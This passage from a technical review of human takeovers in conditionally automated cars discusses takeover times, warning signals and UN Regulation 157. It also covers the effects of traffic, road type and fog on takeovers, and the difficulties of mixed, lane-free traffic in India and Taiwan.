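| 13 driver characteristics, such as age, experience and trust | 1.00 s | 1% |
| Perceived spare capacity | 0.94 s | 13% |
| Both | 0.94 s | 14% |

An average error of about a second is large when most takeovers took only 2 or 3 seconds. Explaining 14% of the variation narrows the spread of the errors by about 7%, from roughly 1.3 seconds to 1.2. If the errors followed a bell curve, a time budget that covered 99% of takeovers would have to exceed the model's prediction by 2.8 seconds. Without the model, it would have to exceed the average takeover time by 3.0 seconds. The model therefore reduces the margin by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 7 metres.

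In practice it would be even smaller, because the useful input came from a questionnaire that people filled in after the takeover, and a car would have to estimate those answers beforehand.

In the same experiment, a straight line explained a far more impressive 96% of the variation when the researchers averaged the takeover times of everyone with the same spare capacity. But averaging removes most of the differences between individual takeovers, and a car has to handle each takeover individually.

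Classifying drivers by takeover time can also mislead. A 2021 model sorted takeovers into under 3 seconds, 3 to 7 seconds, and over 7 seconds with 93% accuracy. In our lognormal illustration, about 2% of takeovers last longer than 7 seconds, so a model could misclassify all of them and still be about 98% accurate, even though these drivers most need the extra time.

The case for finely tuned personal budgets looks weak for now, but there is a better case for responding to a few obvious conditions. Some of the Department for Transport's participants lay across the seat during the automated drive, and a camera could detect that without estimating anybody's mental state. The car could then prompt the person to sit up well before any limit, or slow down to give them more time, since 267 metres takes 8 seconds to cover at 120 km/h but 12 seconds at 80 km/h.

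No amount of prediction helps when a limit appears suddenly, as with cones that the car recognises only 3.6 seconds away.

### Sound, light and vibration

A driver looking at a phone can easily miss a warning light. Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, though music or conversation may mask it. Seat vibration works in a noisy car, but it needs contact with the body and on its own does not indicate what is wrong. Liang and colleagues reproduce the results of a 2019 study that compared these signals in urgent takeovers.

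| Warning | Mean takeover time, phone conversation | Mean takeover time, watching video |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Sound and vibration | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Light and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Light and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Two signals worked better than one, and a third added no visible benefit. Drivers responded about half a second faster to the best warning than to the worst, which is some 15 metres at 120 km/h. That's worth having, but individual times within each condition typically varied by about a second, so a better warning won't eliminate slow responses. A spoken or written reason for the request might do more to help drivers understand it. The Department for Transport suggests clearer details on the display, since its participants often seemed unsure where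 to look.

The safety of a takeover also depends on how the driver switches the system off. In *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles* (Karimi, Barbin and colleagues, 2025), 30 drivers took over by pressing a pedal, pressing a button or turning the wheel, with a time budget of 5 seconds. In the critical test, two crashed cars blocked the lane just beyond a bend. The pedals generally gave the fastest and safest takeovers, while the button gave the slowest and its users came closest to a collision. A likely reason is that braking ends the automation and slows the car in one movement, while a driver who presses a button still has to brake or steer. Only about ten people used each method in the critical test, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences.

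### What simulators can't show

Most of these times come from simulators, because it would be too dangerous to send volunteers towards a real crash site while they look at a phone. Real-road times tend to be shorter. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite studies in which drivers responded faster on the road than in simulators, and faster still after several rides.

Liang and colleagues make a similar comparison using 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds against 2.72 in the meta-analysis. People who test cars for manufacturers are probably trained and watching the road, which may explain much of the gap.

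The Department for Transport's experiment was unusual in running the same scenarios in two simulators, one at UCL and one at Loughborough. When drivers had to slow down for roadworks after taking over, those at UCL took 14 to 19 seconds on average to reach the target speed, depending on what they had been doing. Those at Loughborough took about 3 to 5 seconds. UCL participants took control by steering or using a pedal, while Loughborough participants said "Ready to drive" and waited for a researcher. Either the simulators or the handover methods may explain the gap, so comparisons within one simulator, such as between using a phone and reading a magazine, are safer to rely on than absolute times.

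Nearly all such experiments lack real danger and long drives. A simulated crash can't injure participants, so they may react more slowly or be more willing to take a risk. In the 2025 prediction study, participants knew that a request was coming. It came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, and each session included nine takeovers. The owner of an automated car may have been reading for an hour, or be asleep, when a request comes, and may not have had an unexpected one for months.

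Tests on real roads need a hidden driver or a safety driver, so researchers can't stage a serious emergency, and participants may sense that somebody will rescue them.

### When no request comes

A time budget is useful only if the car issues a takeover request, which it won't do if the software doesn't recognise the traffic cones ahead. Unlike a supervising driver, the fallback user doesn't have to watch the road, so she'll probably notice a missed request only if the car lurches or another driver honks.

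The missed-error model from the section on supervision extends to this case. Let c be the share of limits for which the car issues a request in time, and m the share of requests that end badly because neither the user nor the car's own fallback deals with them. Then:

share of limits left unprotected = (1 − c) + c × m

If c is 99% and m is 1%, about 2% of limits go unprotected, half of them because the car never issues a request. Halving m by giving people better warnings and more time reduces the total to 1.5%. If c is only 90%, the total is nearly 11%, and halving m barely changes it. Research on takeover times deals almost entirely with m. The sources here contain no public data that establish c for any Level 3 car on sale. A maker could estimate it only by finding the limits that its software had missed.

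### What the rules require

The main international rules for Level 3 are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. The original version took effect on 22 January 2021, and the UN treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. The systems may operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, the current version allows 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

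The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". It distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. When the demand begins, the car must switch off any film or game on its built-in screens. This is a good warning, but it doesn't stop the driver from using a phone. The system also has to operate the wipers, lights and demister if the driver will need them to see.

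The Department for Transport explains that the rule gives the user 10 seconds to take control. If they don't, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. In the lognormal illustration, about 3 people in 1,000 would take longer than 10 seconds. Some participants in the Department's experiment also took longer, though none of them knew about the limit.

Raising the speed made it harder to give 10 seconds' notice. In that time, a car travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. At the higher speed, a car with a detection range of 200 metres can't give that much notice of an object it detects, so it has to deal with the object itself, as the regulation requires. If a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² won't prevent it, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre.

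The regulation also requires the car to respond to severe failures with a minimal risk manoeuvre. These failures include a sudden loss of tyre pressure, which SAE expects the fallback user to notice, so the person has less responsibility under the regulation than SAE assigns. The car can't do much about an obstacle that its software hasn't detected, because the emergency manoeuvre depends on the same detection.

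UN Regulation 185, from June 2026, covers more than lane keeping, including systems that rely on a fallback user. It works mainly through the manufacturer's safety case, so a manufacturer that relies on such a user should have to show that the user will be available and able to respond. For example, it might claim that 99 in 100 users who have been watching films for an hour take over within 10 seconds of a request. The simulator studies described here couldn't support that claim, because their automated drives lasted a few minutes at most.

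British policy uses the term "user-in-charge" instead of the levels. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland introduced it in 2022. The user-in-charge sits within reach of the controls, but while the car drives itself she isn't the driver and has no duty to watch the road. She must still be qualified and fit to drive, so she can't be drunk. After a transition demand, she has to take back control and becomes the driver again. Her legal role changes immediately, but she may need another 10 or 20 seconds to regain awareness of the traffic.

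### Does Level 3 ask too much?

The case against Level 3 is the same as Bainbridge's argument about plant operators, except that the user has much less time to take over. The user may forget the road for an hour and then have to drive competently within seconds. When the British government consulted on lane keeping systems, many respondents doubted that 10 seconds would be enough for somebody absorbed in another activity, and requiring users to watch the road had strong support. The Law Commissions rejected that requirement because self-driving has little appeal if users have to keep watching the road.

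Bazilinskyy and colleagues give the critics some support. They took eight professional driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority into real traffic jams, in a car that seemed to drive itself below 60 km/h but was driven by a hidden person. The assessors received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent requests, and took over another 43 times unprompted. They kept checking the mirrors and the neighbouring lanes throughout. The researchers conclude that safe use requires active monitoring, which makes Level 3 less distinct from Level 2.

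I don't think the experiment supports that conclusion. The researchers told the assessors, who judge other drivers for a living, that their main task was to monitor the system, and asked them to comment aloud on what they saw. The study shows how experts supervise when asked to, but not whether an ordinary user who reads in a traffic jam is unsafe.

Makers that still want to build Level 3 cars, as General Motors does, can reasonably reply that safety doesn't depend entirely on the person, because the car has to keep driving during the request and stop if nobody responds. Braking steadily at 4 m/s² from 120 km/h, a car stops in about 139 metres, roughly half the distance it covers before a driver at the 99th percentile touches the controls. Makers can also point out that the realistic alternative is Level 2, in which the Volvo drivers had 3 seconds and no warning. A fallback user may even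 be more alert than a supervising driver. In a 2015 simulator study that the Department for Transport cites, 6% of people who watched videos or read showed signs of drowsiness, compared with 27% of those who supervised the automation.

The strength of this reply depends mostly on speed. In a jam, a slow response does little harm, because a car that stops in its lane when nobody responds is only a nuisance. At 130 km/h, the same stop may put a stationary car in front of fast traffic, and the car can move to the hard shoulder only if there is a shoulder and a gap in traffic. The critics' case is stronger at such speeds. Their best point, though, is that some failures produce no takeover request at any speed, and longer time budgets don't help with those.

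## How traffic density, road type and visibility change takeovers

The traffic around the car affects how well the driver can respond to a takeover request, even when the request comes in good time. The clearest measurements come from a driving-simulator experiment that a team at the Technical University of Munich published in 2016. The team varied the number of vehicles in the neighbouring lanes and kept nearly everything else the same.

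### The Munich experiment

The 72 drivers came from two age groups, one averaging 23 years and the other 67. Their simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. About every six minutes, a broken-down car appeared in its lane 233 metres ahead, and a double beep signalled the driver to take over. The automation switched off at the same moment, leaving the driver 7 seconds to brake or change lanes.

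Each driver took over three times, once with the neighbouring lanes empty, once with 10 vehicles per kilometre in each lane and once with 20. That made 216 takeovers, though the researchers excluded one driver, aged 79, who missed a request. The other vehicles drove at the same speed as the car, 100 or 50 metres apart, and the researchers always put the car beside the middle of a gap. Drivers had room to change lanes every time.

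| Average across drivers | No traffic | 10 vehicles per km | 20 vehicles per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 2.57 s | 3.42 s | 3.51 s |
| Distance covered in that time | 86 m | 114 m | 117 m |
| Strongest braking | 3.4 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.9 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 4.3 m/s² |
| Lowest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.72 s | 1.59 s |

Traffic delayed drivers' first deliberate input by almost a second. That is a large effect, since takeover times within each condition typically varied by 1.0 to 1.3 seconds. Drivers put their hands back on the wheel equally quickly in all three conditions, so the delay came between taking hold of the wheel and making that first input.

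At this speed, responding a second later means having to brake harder. The average driver on the empty road had about 147 metres left at the first input and could have stopped in time by braking at 3.8 m/s². In the densest traffic, the average driver had 116 metres left and would have needed 4.8 m/s². A driver one standard deviation slower than average in that traffic started after 4.7 seconds, with 76 metres left, and would have needed an emergency stop at 7.3 m/s².

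With traffic present, more than about 10% of takeovers ended in a crash with the stopped car or a vehicle in the next lane, significantly more than on the empty road. This figure isn't an estimate of the crash rate in real takeovers, since the researchers acknowledged that a future automated car would probably deal with a stopped vehicle by itself.

Drivers in dense traffic don't seem to have gained much from the extra second they took before acting, though a slower start isn't necessarily worse if the driver uses the time to check the mirrors. At the first input, the average time to collision was about 4.4 seconds on the empty road and 3.5 seconds in the densest traffic. It later fell to 2.8 and 1.6 seconds, so roughly 0.9 seconds of the final 1.2-second difference already existed when the drivers began to act. Those in dense traffic then also braked and swerved harder.

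### Why the first few vehicles matter most

Takeovers took 0.85 seconds longer at 10 vehicles per kilometre than on an empty road. Increasing the density from 10 to 20 added only 0.09 seconds, and none of the measures differed significantly between those two densities.

The most likely explanation is that drivers can see at a glance that swerving into an empty lane is safe. If any vehicle is nearby, they have to find it, judge its distance and speed, and decide whether the gap is big enough. Doubling the number of vehicles doesn't double this work, because only the two vehicles at the ends of the gap matter much.

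The design of the experiment probably contributed too. The researchers always placed the car beside a gap, so heavier traffic couldn't make things worse in the main way it otherwise would, by leaving no gap to move into. The short time budget may also have limited the effect of traffic, since a driver with 7 seconds can't keep looking for long.

A driver can also lose a gap while deciding what to do. Suppose the vehicles in the next lane are 50 metres apart, and the car starts level with the middle of a gap. If the driver brakes at 4 m/s², she drops back level with the vehicle behind the gap after about 3.5 seconds. By then she is also 50 km/h slower than the traffic she wants to join. With vehicles 100 metres apart, she has 5 seconds. Braking before steering is a natural response to uncertainty, but it can leave her without a gap to move into.

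At higher densities, drivers mostly have to brake. The Munich team had earlier tested about 30 vehicles per kilometre and found slower takeovers, harder braking and more crashes than with no traffic. That density is an extreme case, because traffic at 120 km/h becomes unstable above about 18 vehicles per kilometre and tends to slow down. Real queues are much denser but much slower. In a jam moving at 30 km/h, a 3.5-second takeover covers 29 metres rather than the 117 metres covered at 120 km/h, so these results are of little use for judging jam-only Level 3 systems.

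The Munich experiments included no traffic densities between 0 and 10 vehicles per kilometre, so the delay might rise gradually over that range, or a single car in the mirror might cause most of it.

### Traffic that doesn't block the way out

If dense traffic makes takeovers worse because drivers struggle to find a gap, traffic that leaves the escape lane free should do less harm. Du, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density* by putting all the other traffic in the oncoming lanes.

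Eighty university students each took over control eight times in a simulator. They drove on urban and rural roads, with either no oncoming traffic or 15 oncoming vehicles per kilometre. The instructions set a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h). The hazards included a cyclist in the lane, roadworks and a bend without markings. The request to take over came 4 or 7 seconds before the hazard. When something blocked their lane, the students could always move into the adjacent one.

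Oncoming traffic did not significantly change takeover time or how hard the students braked or steered. Takeover time averaged between 2.1 and 2.4 seconds in every condition. But in the four events that required a lane change, oncoming traffic reduced the lowest time to collision. The table shows averages across the two levels of mental load that the students worked under.

| Request given | No oncoming traffic | Heavy oncoming traffic |
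|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds ahead | 1.4 s | 1.3 s |
| 7 seconds ahead | 3.3 s | 2.7 s |

Du and colleagues think drivers came closer to the hazard because they took longer to decide. That's possible, but the takeover times don't show a delay, so any hesitation must have come after the first input. The students may have touched the brake promptly and then waited to see what the oncoming cars would do before moving over.

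The true effect could be larger than these averages suggest. Du and colleagues recorded the time to collision as missing when a student hit the hazard or left the road, so their average excludes the worst takeovers. The Munich team instead counted a crash as zero seconds.

The students had a smaller safety margin when oncoming traffic was heavy, but they didn't rate themselves as significantly less ready to take over. A car that relied on drivers to say when they needed more help would not detect the smaller margin.

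### How traffic interacts with side tasks

Half the Munich drivers played Twenty Questions with the experimenter while the car drove, as a stand-in for a hands-free phone call. The game narrowed their gaze, which spread more than 50% wider from side to side in drivers who didn't play. Yet the game had no significant overall effect on takeovers, and traffic slowed takeovers by about the same amount in both groups. Players may have come closer to a collision, but that result isn't reliable evidence because the overall effect wasn't significant.

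Du and colleagues found that traffic and mental load interacted in their effect on where drivers looked, but not on when they acted. The student drivers watched a sequence of images on a tablet and had to say whether each matched the one before it or, in the harder version, the one two places back. In heavy oncoming traffic, they looked up about 0.9 seconds after the takeover request during the easier version and 1.3 seconds after it during the harder one. With no oncoming traffic, the times did not differ significantly.

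Perhaps the students with attention to spare kept an eye on the road when it looked busy, and those absorbed in the harder task couldn't. Du and colleagues suggest this but didn't analyse where the students looked before the request. A car at 56 km/h travels about 6 metres in the 0.4 seconds that separated the responses, but the difference had disappeared by the time the students touched the controls.

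*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that could best separate the effects of traffic from those of side tasks. Fifty-seven people drove at three densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three memory tasks of increasing difficulty, giving 466 usable takeovers. The setting was close to Munich's, with a crash blocking a motorway lane 7 seconds ahead, but the speed limit was 100 km/h. However, the paper doesn't break the results down by density or task, so it can't confirm or contradict the Munich result.

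It does give some indirect support to the idea that looking for a gap takes time. Drivers who took longer to act tended to check their side mirrors more. Drivers who reported little spare capacity also braked and steered more sharply.

These are only correlations, and the ratings came after each takeover. A long search in the mirrors could cause a late response, or it could be a sign that the driver was already confused.

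### Motorways, streets and the kind of hazard

Most takeover experiments take place on simulated motorways, where early Level 3 systems operate. *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (2026) compares a motorway with city streets. Eighteen drivers took over in both settings while listening to music, watching a video or summarising the news. They reacted more slowly in the city, found it more demanding and spread their gaze more widely. Summarising the news caused the longest delays, and heart-rate signs of stress were strongest when drivers had a demanding task in the city.

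This fits the Munich result, since drivers have more to check on a city street. With 18 people, though, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. City streets and motorways also differ in speed, sight lines, junctions and pedestrians, so comparing them can't show which of these slows people down.

Slower reactions don't necessarily make takeovers more dangerous in the city, because cars travel more slowly there. A car at 50 km/h covers 56 metres in 4 seconds, less than the 86 metres that the Munich group quickest to react covered in 2.57 seconds. But a pedestrian can step out from behind a van 20 metres away, which is too close for a takeover request to help.

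In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) kept the simulator and the side tasks the same and changed the hazard. Their 38 drivers faced either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, or a crashed car in the left lane. Before the takeover request, the drivers had no side task, held a conversation or did a memory task.

With no side task, drivers needed about 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds for the crashed car. They also braked harder for the pedestrian, averaging 3.3 m/s² compared with 2.1 m/s² for the car. The side tasks changed the duration by less than a second for either hazard, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Azimi and colleagues conclude that the hazard matters more than what the driver was doing beforehand.

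That seems right for these two hazards, but the 6.5-second difference is in manoeuvre time, not takeover time. Timing started at the driver's first input and stopped when the driver had come to a halt, changed lanes or passed the hazard. A driver who stops for a pedestrian takes longer by this measure than one who steers around a wreck, even if both react perfectly. The simulator also recorded vehicle data only once a second, which is fine for a 15-second manoeuvre but too coarse for reaction times.

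Surprisingly, drivers rated the drive as less mentally demanding with the memory task than with nothing to do, by about 1.3 points from a baseline of 3.9. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare event is itself tiring, much as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. The drivers may also have neglected the memory task to watch the road, in which case the experiment provides little evidence about people who are absorbed in another task.

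### Fog that never hid the car ahead

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022) found no slowing effect of fog in 540 simulated takeovers. A delay might have been expected because fog, like traffic, can make the situation harder to understand.

Thirty drivers watched videos while their car followed another at 80 km/h on a three-lane motorway. Visibility was either more than 1,000 metres or, in light fog, 140 metres. When a voice asked the driver to take over, the car ahead either kept its speed or braked at 2 or 4 m/s². Drivers first pressed a button to switch to manual driving and then used the pedals or the steering wheel.

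Drivers pressed the button after 3.1 seconds on average, and neither the fog, the following distance nor the braking ahead made a significant difference. The time from pressing the button to the first real input depended on urgency. It was 5.3 seconds when the car ahead kept its speed, 3.7 when it braked gently and 2.7 when it braked hard. Fog again made no significant difference.

This is probably because drivers could always see the vehicle they had to respond to, even in the fog. The car followed 2, 3 or 4 seconds behind the one in front, which at 80 km/h is 44, 67 or 89 metres, and the fog hid only what was more than 140 metres away.

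The same fog would have mattered a great deal in the Munich scenario. At 120 km/h, the driver would have first seen the stopped car from 140 metres, 4.2 seconds before reaching it, rather than from 233 metres, 7 seconds before. She could have taken the wheel when she heard the beeps, but for the first 2.8 seconds she wouldn't have known why she needed to.

Peng and colleagues note that earlier experiments on fog contradict each other. This could be partly because the fog hid the hazard in some experiments but not in others. Their own result is good evidence that light fog doesn't delay a response to a nearby vehicle, but it doesn't show that visibility is unimportant.

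### Why the results differ

The experiments timed different things in different situations, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

| Experiment | What changed | What the time covers | Effect on the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Vehicles in the neighbouring lanes | Request to steering by 2° or braking by 10% | 0.85 to 0.94 s longer |
| Du and colleagues | Oncoming vehicles, escape lane free | Request to steering by 2° or moving a pedal by 1% | Not significant |
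| Peng and colleagues | Fog, with the car ahead still visible | Request to button, then button to first input | Not significant for either |
| Azimi and colleagues | Pedestrian instead of crashed car | First input to clearing the hazard | About 6.5 s longer |

The pedal thresholds may matter more than they seem to. A 1% press can be just a foot coming to rest on the pedal, which can happen before the driver understands the situation. A 10% press of the brake is more likely to reflect a decision. If traffic mainly delays decisions, a lower threshold will tend to miss the delay.

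Urgency also affects takeovers. Du and colleagues suspect that all their scenarios looked so urgent that students reacted by reflex, which would also explain why a longer warning didn't slow them down. A driver who sees an empty lane and a distant obstacle has more choice about when to act than one who finds a cyclist directly ahead.

The results suggest that traffic slows a takeover when it blocks the driver's escape path. Traffic elsewhere has a smaller effect, and it affects the safety margin rather than the reaction. Most of the evidence for the first point comes from the Munich experiment, which should be repeated with an unblocked lane, a blocked lane and a lane with a gap.

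### What a designer could change

The simplest remedy is to ask drivers to take over earlier when traffic is dense. Du and colleagues tested earlier requests, but not requests timed according to traffic. Giving drivers 7 seconds instead of 4 raised the minimum time to collision by about 1.4 seconds in heavy oncoming traffic, more than twice the reduction caused by the traffic. It also reduced peak acceleration from about 3.4 to 2.5 m/s².

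As a rough estimate from the Munich figures, the car would have to request a takeover about a second earlier in traffic, at 267 metres from the obstacle instead of 233, to leave the driver as much distance at the first input as on an empty road. Slow responders would need the request slightly earlier still. This works only if the car detects the obstacle that early, and in dense traffic other vehicles may hide it.

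Richer cues could shorten the search. Du and colleagues propose highlighting the most important hazards for the driver when oncoming traffic is heavy. Peng and colleagues suggest that the car tell the driver how urgent the situation is and what to do, through speech or a windscreen display. The Munich team recommends a series of warnings instead of one short sound, because a driver playing Twenty Questions took 5 seconds to notice the beeps. None of the three teams tested its proposal in these experiments. A cue showing which neighbouring lane is free would seem the most useful, since it addresses the step that traffic delays, but a wrong cue could cause the driver to hit another car.

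The car could also slow down while the driver prepares to take over. If it braked at 3 m/s² from the moment of the request, after 3.5 seconds it would have covered 98 metres instead of 117 and slowed to 82 km/h. The driver could then stop before the obstacle by braking at 1.9 m/s² instead of 4.8. The Munich team studied automatic braking during takeovers in 2014 and regarded it as a way to make them less critical.

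Slowing the car creates difficulties in the traffic where it would help most. A car at 82 km/h is 38 km/h slower than the traffic in the lane it may need to join, and drivers behind it also have to react. Slowing is therefore more suitable for a driver who will stop than for one who will change lanes. Braking more gently over a longer distance would reduce the conflict with other traffic, but again the car would have to detect the problem sooner.

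UN rules already require the car to switch off films and games on its own screens when it issues a takeover request. Heavy traffic might justify blocking distracting tasks before any request, for example when a motorway fills up, but the evidence is thin. Harder tasks delayed the students' first look at the road in heavy traffic, but not their first input, and none of these experiments compared blocked with unblocked tasks at different densities. If Azimi and colleagues are right that idle waiting is a burden, blocking every activity could make some drivers less alert.

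A car could also avoid handing over control in the most difficult situations. The Munich team concluded that a takeover may not be appropriate in every situation. When both neighbouring lanes are full and the obstacle is close, braking in the lane is often the only safe response, and the car can start braking sooner than a person who has just looked up from a phone.

### Night, heavy rain and real roads

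All these results come from simulators, and none of the experiments tested darkness or heavy rain. Both could make takeovers harder in ways that light fog doesn't. Someone who has been looking at a bright screen sees less in the dark at first. Dipped headlights light up perhaps 60 metres of road, which a car at 120 km/h covers in 1.8 seconds. Drivers also see other vehicles as pairs of lights, which makes their distance and speed harder to judge, and making those judgements seems to be what slows takeovers in traffic.

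Heavy rain affects the mirrors and side windows as well as the windscreen, so it may hide a vehicle beside the car even when the driver can still see the road ahead. It also increases the stopping distance. The average driver in dense traffic in Munich needed to brake at 4.8 m/s², which a dry road allows comfortably but a very wet one may not. A takeover that would be late but adequate on a dry road could therefore end in a crash in the rain, even if the takeover time is the same.

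These experiments also don't show how rain and traffic together affect takeovers. Other drivers slow down in bad weather and some leave larger gaps, which would help, but spray and poor visibility would make those gaps harder to find. On real roads, other drivers can also make room for a car that is braking and signalling. The vehicles in the Munich simulation held their speed and spacing at the moment of the request, which may have made its crash rate too high. The rate may instead be too low, because the drivers had taken over in a practice drive and knew that more requests would come.

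Researchers could safely test whether the Munich delay exists outside the simulator. With a safety driver on board, they could ask for non-urgent takeovers on real motorways at different traffic densities, by day and by night, and measure how long people take to check the mirrors and find a gap. This would not show how often the delay ends in a crash.

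## Unstructured traffic: mixed vehicles and weak lane discipline

Unstructured traffic mixes many vehicle types, and its lanes, markings and right-of-way rules are weak or widely ignored. On many city streets in India and Taiwan, motorcycles move into any gap that is wide enough, and drivers pay little attention to lane lines. The markings may be faint or missing, but repainting them wouldn't necessarily help, because drivers also ignore lines they can see. In the Munich simulator, by contrast, vehicles drove in marked lanes at a single speed, 50 or 100 metres apart.

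### One road in Chennai

Agrawal, Asaithambi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Lanes*, measured this kind of traffic on a divided, nominally six-lane main road in Chennai. Drones filmed about 550 metres of the road for 36 minutes during a morning peak, and software tracked 5,891 vehicles.

| Vehicle | Share of traffic | Median width | Median time gap to the vehicle ahead | Median gap when stopped |
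|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-wheeler | 70.8% | 0.73 m | 0.49 s | 0.55 m |
| Car | 20.4% | 1.85 m | 1.21 s | 1.32 m |
| Auto-rickshaw (three-wheeled taxi) | 7.3% | 1.35 m | 0.81 s | 0.83 m |
| Light commercial vehicle | 0.5% | 2.23 m | 1.08 s | 0.99 m |
| Bus or heavy lorry | 0.9% | 2.92 m | 1.57 s | 0.71 m |

Both gaps are measured from front to back, and those for commercial vehicles rest on fewer than 20 observations each. Based on the vehicle widths, a car and a motorcycle sharing a 3.5-metre lane have about 0.9 metres left for the space between them and on their outer sides. Two-wheelers also drift more than cars; in congestion, their sideways speed typically varied by 0.25 m/s, compared with 0.09 m/s for cars.

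Traffic density is a poor guide here, although it worked well enough on the simulated motorway. Agrawal and colleagues divided the road into patches 20 metres long and 3 metres wide. One patch held about five vehicles on average, mostly two-wheelers, moving at 31 km/h. That is 255 vehicles per kilometre in a strip narrower than most lanes, compared with 20 per kilometre in each lane in the densest traffic of the main Munich experiment. Another patch held only about two vehicles, but large ones had blocked the road and traffic was moving at under 2 km/h.

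Stop-and-go waves moved backwards through the Chennai traffic at 3.7 to 4.6 m/s, much as they do on motorways with lanes.

Taiwan's streets have a similar mix. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *HetroD*, filmed six busy sites there by drone for 17.5 hours and extracted 65,400 trajectories. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists made up 69.9% of the road users, and scooters outnumbered cars and lorries. The share is 62.1% in a drone dataset from a junction in China, 39.4% in one from German junctions and 11.5% in Waymo's public driving data. Busy junctions attract more pedestrians than a typical stretch of road, so these figures aren't national averages. Still, a prediction model trained mainly on Waymo's data would get few examples of this kind of traffic.

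### Detection and lane keeping

An automated car first has to detect the vehicles around it. The software behind the Chennai measurements detected only 93% of vehicles, even from above, where little blocks the view. Detection is harder with a camera at road level. For *MotoVerse*, Paturkar, Gangisetty and Jawahar (2026) filmed dense Indian traffic from motorcycles and selected 949 clips. In 210 of them (22%), other vehicles substantially hid important road users.

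After detecting an object, the software has to classify it. The detector that Paturkar and colleagues used to prepare their data sorted vehicles into motorcycles, cars, buses and trucks, with no obvious category for auto-rickshaws. If an automated car's software classifies an auto-rickshaw as a car, it may use the wrong width and predict the wrong movements.

Conventional lane keeping steers by painted lines, so it can't work where there aren't any. Where drivers ignore the lines, a system that keeps steering by them may be worse than one that switches off. A car centred in a 3.5-metre lane leaves 0.83 metres on each side, so a motorcycle 0.73 metres wide could fit with only 10 centimetres to spare. A human driver would probably move over to let the rider through, but a lane-centring system would steer back towards the middle.

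### Car-following without a single leader

Adaptive cruise control normally follows the nearest vehicle ahead in its lane at a set time gap. Without lanes, the software has to work out which vehicle, if any, the car is following.

*Leader-Follower Identification Methodology for Non-Lane Disciplined Heterogeneous Traffic Using Steady State Features* (2025) shows how hard it is to identify which vehicle another is following, even with complete recordings. The usual rules pair a vehicle with the nearest one ahead if that vehicle is within 30 metres, overlaps it laterally and stays in front for at least 5 seconds. Applied to data on 3,005 vehicles in Chennai, these rules produced 2,125 pairs. In 209 of the 707 pairs with a car behind, the vehicle in front was a two-wheeler.

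In many of the pairs, the rear vehicle wasn't really following the one ahead. In one pair, the rear driver was shifting sideways and looking for a chance to overtake. In another, the rear vehicle was steadily closing a large gap. Drivers who are following usually leave more space at higher speeds, but among the car pairs the gap didn't consistently grow with speed. To exclude false pairs, the researchers checked whether the two vehicles' speeds rose and fell together with a short delay. That check requires several seconds of data, which is too long to wait when a moving car may need to brake.

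A long following distance leaves room for motorcycles to cut in. At 30 km/h, a time gap of 2 seconds is about 17 metres. When a motorcycle moves into the middle of it, the gap drops to roughly 0.9 seconds, and the cruise control brakes to restore the original distance, which makes room for the next rider.

Unnecessary braking is risky for whoever is behind. At the median time gap, a two-wheeler following at 30 km/h is about 4 metres from the car's bumper. If the car brakes and the rider brakes equally hard one second later, she closes 8.3 metres, so she has to brake harder or swerve to avoid a collision.

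### Predicting where scooters will go

Chen and colleagues tested two leading prediction models, MTR and Wayformer, on HetroD. Both use road users' recent movements to forecast several possible paths. The score, where lower is better, is roughly the distance in metres between the best forecast's endpoint and the actual one, plus a penalty of up to 1 if the model gave that forecast a low probability.

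After training on Waymo's data, MTR had an error of 2.28 on Waymo's own test scenes and 6.71 on HetroD. Wayformer's error on HetroD was higher, at 10.75. The table shows MTR's error by road user and surroundings for three sets of training data.

| HetroD test cases | Trained on Waymo | Trained on the Chinese junction | Trained on HetroD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and larger vehicles | 3.64 | 2.55 | 0.83 |
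| Two-wheelers | 8.69 | 4.63 | 1.16 |
| Pedestrians | 2.85 | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Less dense and mixed surroundings | 5.01 | 3.08 | 0.90 |
| Denser, more mixed surroundings | 8.04 | 4.25 | 1.06 |

As the traffic became denser and more mixed, the error grew by 60% for the model trained on Waymo's data, 38% for the one trained in China and 18% for the one trained on HetroD. The measure of traffic combines the number of road users within 10 metres with the variety of their types, so it can't separate the effects of density and variety. The errors are lowest for pedestrians largely because they don't go far, so they aren't necessarily easy to predict.

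The gap between training sets also overstates how much American and Taiwanese traffic differ. Waymo recorded its data from cars, while the other two sets come from drones, which keep every road user in view. Chen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to this difference in viewpoint. Training on the Chinese drone data roughly halved the overall error, to 3.30.

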